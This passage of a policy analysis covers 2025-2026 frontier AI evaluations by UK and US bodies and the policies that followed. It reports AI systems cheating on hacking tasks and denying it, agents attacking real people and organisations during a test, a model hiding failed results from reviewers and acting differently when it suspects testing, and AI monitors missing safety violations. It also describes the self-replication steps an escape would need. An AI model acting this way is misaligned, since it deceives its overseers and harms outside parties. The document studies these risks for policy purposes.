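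The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It then worked with AISI to test models including OpenAI's o1. In the American part of the test, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14.

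The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That autumn CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their working material. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so its results call for some caution, but sceptics can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The results can help a company choose a model, but they are little help in judging whether a model would try to escape its operators.

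American testing has since become harder to follow from outside. In August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but would not publish it. CAISI may also have been renamed again. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentioned a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which looks like the same body.

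### The abilities an escape would require

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and summarised the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The part most relevant to loss of control concerns self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copy running. AISI split this into smaller tasks, such as getting model weights, renting computing power and keeping access to it. The best models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in 2023, but by the summer of 2025 two models completed more than 60%.

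That does not mean a model had a 60% chance of escaping. A real escape would require several of these steps in sequence, without anyone noticing, and AISI thought that models were unlikely to manage this outside the laboratory. Suppose there are four steps, the model has a 60% chance of completing each, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of success is

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%.

If the chance of success at each step rises to 90%, the chance of completing every step rises to about 66%. A moderate improvement on the separate tasks can therefore make completing the whole sequence much more likely.

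AISI also found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it saw none do so spontaneously. Its testers found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system they examined, but for two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

AISI also tracks the length of task a model can complete alone, a measure that appears in the International AI Safety Report. Evaluators estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task, then find the task length at which the model still succeeds at a fixed rate. In late 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that, in an estimate AISI published in May 2026, the doubling time had fallen to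 under five months by February, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

If models can complete one-hour tasks today, they would manage eight-hour tasks in two years if that length doubles every eight months, and about 28-hour tasks if it doubles every five. But estimates based on a few months of new releases can change a lot when one unusually strong model arrives. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because the model usually has a clear goal and a definite way to tell whether it has succeeded.

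### Zero Energy

For a more realistic test, the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The table shows its main results for 2026, taken from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

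| Range | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
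| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI built Zero Energy after consulting the National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that the designers deliberately left open, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses, and they did so without human help. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but it might not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be due to chance.

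GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks were also cheap, at a median of $168 per run. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At the median cost, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs.

AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A range that models solve every time can't show how much better the next model is, so AISI now needs a harder test. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

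### How much would carry over to the real world?

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

The setup error probably matters least. The head start helped, because any real attack includes getting an initial foothold, but the models still had to get through the rest of the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failure shows the extra access wasn't enough by itself.

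The safeguards were disabled for this result, so for now a member of the public can't point GPT-6.2 Astra at a company and expect the same. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken the safeguards of every system in its 2025 report, and people who run an open model can remove its safeguards. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in the autumn of 2026, so if that gap holds, an open model of similar ability could appear in the first half of 2027.

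The lack of defenders is the main reason for caution. A company's security team can notice an intruder, disconnect a machine and change the passwords. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an outside security firm, found that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at discovering and exploiting software flaws, averaging 100% success against 85%. But it scored only 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model. The large jump on Zero Energy therefore seems to have come from skills other than hiding, and a network without defenders doesn't test hiding.

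Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI, by contrast, thought its result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the two organisations used different targets.

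Capability tests measure what a model can do, but loss of control also depends on what it tends to do. A model that could break into any company would not necessarily do so unless told to. AISI also has some evidence about models' tendencies, part of it found by accident. In July 2026 it tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

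Later that month, a routine test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) produced one of the incidents that Narayan reported to Parliament. Agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their filters, so the 8% rate can't be applied to ordinary use. But a tendency that appears in 8% of runs is almost certain to appear at least once in a hundred runs, and companies run agents far more times than that.

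The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but needed two months to resume most of its testing. Giving an agent internet access makes a test more realistic because it can show what a real attacker could do with the agent, but the agent could also attack real systems itself.

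Tests of what a model tends to do can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected this (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

Catastrophic risk also depends on conditions outside the model. Breaking into one company could be expensive without killing anyone. To cause mass deaths, an attacker or an escaped agent would have to disable something people's lives depend on, such as a regional power supply, and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. None of the ranges measures whether this could happen. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing.

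### The letter of 29 November

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, went beyond test results in a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026. Their argument, as quoted by Faisal and by Self (2026), in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*, had four parts:

1. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
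2. Nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and there is no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.
3. On the current course, AI's capabilities could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.
4. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only after it has begun.

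De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that the third point is true. They gave no probability and did not claim that loss of control was likely.

Most of the evidence on self-improvement came from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A chart described by Willison (2026) shows that OpenAI's daily AI spending per researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

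These figures show that the companies use far more AI, but not how much faster they make progress. Spending measures what goes into research rather than what comes out, and a company can decide for itself what counts as work that AI "led". Suppose that AI did 26% of the work on a new model instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace. The project would take 74% as long, so the largest possible gain in speed would be

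1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times.

That speedup would be useful to a company but hardly an explosion. If AI did 50% of the work, research could go at most 2 times faster. The limit rises to 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so most of the acceleration would come near the end, when people had little work left to hand over. This supports de Zoete and Burnikell's warning that clear evidence could come late. The real gains could be much smaller, though, because experiments also need chips and time, which a faster researcher can't always supply.

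The companies had reasons to promote these figures, because a product that can help build its successor attracts investors. Critics were not convinced when Anthropic warned earlier that AI might soon improve itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. An engineer using AI to write code faster does not count. Recursive self-improvement would mean that each model builds a better one with little human involvement, and Anthropic's 26% is still a long way from that.

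AISI's own experiments strengthened the case that current safety methods have "significant limitations". One method is to have a model review the records of other AI systems, since agents produce far more text than people can read. According to Faisal, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When it could also read the reviewed model's written reasoning, it missed them in 51%. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified. GPT-6.2 Astra had also hidden failed results from reviewers.

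If two reviewers each missed 19% of violations independently, both would miss only about 4%. But two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same violations, so adding copies would help less. This is good evidence that a particular form of oversight is unreliable today, but weaker evidence about more capable models, which might be better at both spotting and hiding violations.

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science could not rule out an existential threat but had little direct evidence of how models evade oversight. Three years later, AISI had measured some forms of evasion. De Zoete and Burnikell still had to extrapolate from current models to much more capable ones, and they were highly uncertain about that extrapolation.

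### What did Burnham do with it?

Burnham appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee the day after the letter was dated. He read the letter's conclusion aloud, including the words "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. He had also asked AISI to publish the letter, which let readers check his account against it.

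Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement released the same afternoon, was less cautious. It quoted Burnham saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without the doubt that de Zoete and Burnikell had expressed. He wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would have four guardrails:

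- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The prime minister quoted the assessment in his speech, so the link between the two is direct, but it is much less clear that the letter caused the policy. Burnham had already told the UN on 22 September that Britain would work towards standards for the most capable systems, and the October measures had followed. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter's date. A new Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 take more than a day to prepare, so officials had probably decided on much of the announcement already. The letter gave Burnham an expert reason for the announcement, and may have been written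 with his appearance in mind.

The recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions also influenced the announcement. Burnham told MPs that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Most of his firm domestic commitments were about cyberattacks. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit ministers to reviewing whether its rules should cover government services. The Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. These are sensible responses to people who attack with AI, but de Zoete and Burnikell were mainly worried about AI that people can't oversee.

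The Manchester Compact addresses that worry more directly. But De Zoete and Burnikell had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend, so if the Compact's first guardrail is a condition for release, no frontier model currently meets it. Companies can sign up without changing anything if the guardrail is only a goal. Prompt incident reporting and independent checks are more useful starting points, because companies could begin both now.

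The timetable is slow compared with the progress AISI has measured in AI. AISI was due to publish details of proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, but the leaders' summit that Burnham will host is not until November 2027. If the length of hacking tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will more than quadruple by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit. He also needs the agreement of China and of the United States, which has rejected global governance of AI.

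Prime Minister Burnham will chair the new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee is meant to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, so it won't necessarily prioritise safety. It could still repair some of the damage from July, when his government broke up the science department. Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, called it a mistake to spread responsibility for AI across four departments. As chair, Burnham can settle disputes between them if he keeps attending.

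### Too little, or the wrong danger?

Critics had raised most of the relevant objections before the letter appeared. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), written in September, took Anthropic's warnings about control seriously but argued that they should not become an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate rivalry with Beijing. That concern applies to the Manchester Compact too. Rules written around what OpenAI and Anthropic can already do might be too expensive for smaller competitors, and a compact without China would leave out the developers of the best open models.

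Campaigners wanted faster action. In September, a group of heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Brakel (2026) said governments must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, but announced no such limit. If the letter is right that clear evidence may come too late, waiting for it is a poor plan. But the letter also expressed high uncertainty, and a limit would need a workable definition of self-improvement, or it could ban ordinary programming tools.

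Others wanted Labour to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argued that the 2024 promise had relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities, and that these now existed. AISI's test results support this argument for hacking, which it has measured directly. AISI wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop best practice with companies. That may help it keep their cooperation, but it leaves ministers to decide what happens when a company refuses a test or ignores the result.

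MPs have also had trouble questioning the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a request to meet. Because a prime minister quotes the institute's judgments to Parliament, AISI should expect MPs to ask how it reached them.

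## Did the American assessments change American policy?

Major American policies are hard to trace to particular assessments. President Biden signed the broadest federal order on AI before most of the reports existed, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration took dangerous AI much more seriously in 2026, after models became far better at hacking and AI agents broke out of tests. The assessments may have given officials ideas and experience to use once events made action urgent, but the evidence for that is mixed.

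### What would show influence?

The clearest evidence that an assessment changed policy would be an official document that cites it as a reason for acting. Testimony from the officials involved would be nearly as good, though they may credit a careful study for a decision they actually made under pressure. New funding or staff would also count, unless the department had already planned to add them.

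Similar language in an assessment and a later policy is the easiest evidence of influence to find and the most misleading, because it counts only if the idea had no earlier source. Gladstone proposed licences for powerful models in March 2024, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a framework with licences that September. A later licensing bill could have been influenced by any of these proposals.

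Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether a report influenced a policy. If officials cite the report in 30% of the policies it influenced and 1% of the others, finding a citation raises the probability of influence from 50% to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.01) ≈ 97%.

Presidents rarely cite reports in their orders, so a missing citation is only weak evidence that a report had no influence. To illustrate with invented percentages, if the probability that a report influenced a policy starts at 50%, and the policy would lack a citation 70% of the time if the report influenced it and 99% of the time if it didn't, finding no citation lowers the probability only to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.99) ≈ 41%. A resemblance between the policy and the report is also weak evidence of influence, because many people were proposing similar things. If the policy would resemble the report 90% of the time with influence and 60%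 of the time without it, a resemblance raises the probability from 50% to only 60%.

### The order that came first

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages. It led to several of the assessments, so in those cases policy produced the reports and not the other way round. Among other things, it required:

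- the Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN weapons;
- the yearly assessments of the risks to critical infrastructure;
- a study of AI and biological threats, which the Pentagon had to commission from the National Academies;
- a Commerce Department report on models with public weights.

Biden also used the Defense Production Act to make developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that narrow field.

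The order already covered loss of control, defining the models of concern partly by their potential for "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Gladstone and RAND published later, so they can't have introduced the idea to federal policy. The British papers came out only five days before the order, too late to have shaped much of it.

Other influences are easier to find. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and in July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. No official has made a comparable public statement about the Gladstone report's influence.

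Biden's order also led to a national security memorandum in October 2024, which told the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour and a model's ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. Gladstone had warned about most of these dangers seven months earlier, but so had the companies and the order.

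### What survived the revocation?

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American AI dominance.

The requirement to report large training runs ended, along with the yearly infrastructure assessments. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule.

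Finished reports remained available, and at least one unfinished study continued, which the National Academies published in March 2025. It found that existing AI tools could help design toxins but not a new virus. The testing institute also kept operating under its new name, partly because its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and didn't depend on the reporting rule.

The 2022 act that led to RAND's assessment was unaffected, because a president can't revoke a law, but the act places no duties on AI companies.

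### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a few actions that deal directly with dangerous AI, so its reputation for ignoring safety is only partly fair. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security.

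The plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks" in hacking and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. It also called for research into how models reach their outputs and how people can control them. Institutions with federal research funding, it said, should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

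The plan's case for studying control was mostly about reliability. If nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output, it is hard to trust the model in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. The research might also help with a system that resists shutdown, but the plan did not discuss human extinction or an AI takeover.

The continuity with Biden's order is clearer than the influence of any assessment. In 2024, the Homeland Security report pointed to weak rules on DNA orders, but Biden's order had already started work on screening. The White House also received more than 10,000 public comments while writing the plan, so it is practically impossible to show that a recommendation had only one source.

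In December 2025 the president moved further away from regulation with an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order opens by invoking national and economic security and American "dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order was meant to protect companies from costly and inconsistent state laws.

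### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

That same month Trump signed the defence act for fiscal 2026, in which Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess rival countries' efforts to develop it, and examine how it would affect the armed forces. It must also write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's, including how people would stay in charge of decisions.

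Congress gave the committee until 31 January 2027 to report and until the end of 2027 to finish its work. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline or how much progress the committee has made.

This section of the act is perhaps the most plausible example of Gladstone's work influencing American law. Beall's speech on AGI and the Defense Department came seven months before the act. But in November 2024 a congressional commission on China had already recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The committee must study rivals, which fits the commission's recommendation, as well as risks, which fits Beall's. Without testimony from the members or staff who drafted the section, there is no good way to tell which mattered more.

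### The reversal of 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through AISI's small test network. In May, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before they reached the market.

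Trump went further on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He justified it on the grounds that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop secret benchmarks for models' hacking ability within 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing a model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

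The order cites none of the assessments and covers far fewer dangers than most of them. Its benchmarks test for hacking, but not for help with biological weapons or attempts to evade human control. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

Even so, Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the framework it agreed with the companies, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether a developer could still share a model with a foreign government. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House had met the leading companies about the framework on 4 August, three days after the order's deadline. Smaller labs were unhappy that the framework was secret. A voluntary review also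 feels less voluntary after the government cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord with four safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. They also agreed to try to stop those systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order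 and industry accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order is probably why CAISI was renamed. It will also make federal documents harder to compare with the assessments, because "super intelligence" may now refer to any AI system, including a chatbot for passport renewals.

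The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced them on 3 December, after a meeting of its Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It was already at work in October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a campaign group's plan to make companies reveal AI's role in building new models. By 31 December each company must set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance.

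The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its rules perfectly even if those rules are weak.

### Three bills, and one that stalled

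Some members of Congress had wanted compulsory evaluation for years. In December 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a federal office to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring the Energy Department to test advanced systems for risks including loss of control, and barring developers from deploying a system unless they took part. Neither bill became law. A year later Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

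Another group, including Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a separate bill, but those talks had stalled by the day of the White House accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. The White House's proposal to Congress would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

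By December there were three detailed proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main rule | Sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside the companies | models must meet federal safety standards before internal or external use | both parties |
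| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | no release without federal approval | a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards | a Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with loss of control. It would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight and set limits on how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

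Most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in that time. The delay would give the regulator time to hire evaluators and decide what they should measure. In a critique of another proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement don't yet exist.

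A regulator with emergency powers looks a lot like Gladstone's plan. But by late 2026 these ideas had been circulating for more than three years, and the liability rule seems to fit that summer's escapes better than it fits anything the assessments described in 2024.

### Why did the government act?

ChatGPT and company warnings largely explain Biden's order, but they don't explain the timing of the 2026 changes well. Both had been around for years by then, and Trump had removed the rules even after hearing the warnings.

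The timing of these policies fits new evidence of danger much better than it fits the assessments. The testing agreements and the June order followed the first Mythos results, and the accord followed reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other companies. By then, OpenAI agents had also accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website, Nextgov reported in September. The accord's promise about unintended access covers almost exactly this kind of incident.

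People who knew about the talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Gladstone had quoted worried lab employees in 2024, but anonymously. Senators seem to have been more persuaded by one named researcher who gave up his job, understandably, since they could ask him questions.

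The midterm elections, held five weeks after the accord, probably mattered as well. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a political committee that supports Trump, which gave him reason not to go too far. A voluntary accord addressed both pressures. It wasn't only a campaign gesture, however, because the White House set the deadlines a month after the vote.

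Competition with China explains the form of the policy better than its timing. An administration that fears falling behind will choose 30 days of voluntary access over a licence that could take months. That fear also gives it a reason to test models and protect their weights, since a stolen model would help China catch up.

### Kept for later, or shelved?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy ideas often wait for years until a crisis creates an opening for them. On this view, a report is unlikely to change policy in the month it comes out. When Mythos appeared, the government already had an institute, CAISI, that had tested frontier models since 2024 and could extend its agreements to three more companies within weeks. People who had spent years on compute thresholds, emergency powers and incident reporting could also help Congress write detailed bills quickly. The assessments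 were part of that work, and some of their authors continued it.

The institute is the best example of useful preparation, but it came from the policies of 2023, not from Gladstone or RAND. Under Trump's June order, the NSA decides which models need attention, while the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, is only consulted. This was a reasonable choice because the NSA has much more experience with hacking, but the order made little use of the staff the government had assembled to study AI.

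The evidence that officials shelved the reports is stronger when the documents are considered individually. The Homeland Security office that wrote about CBRN weapons has closed, it is unclear whether the department ever wrote the civilian strategy required by the 2022 act, and Gladstone's proposed regulator still doesn't exist. Gladstone's report was meant to inform a modest decision about whether the State Department's bureau should monitor AI, but the department has never told the public whether the bureau now does.
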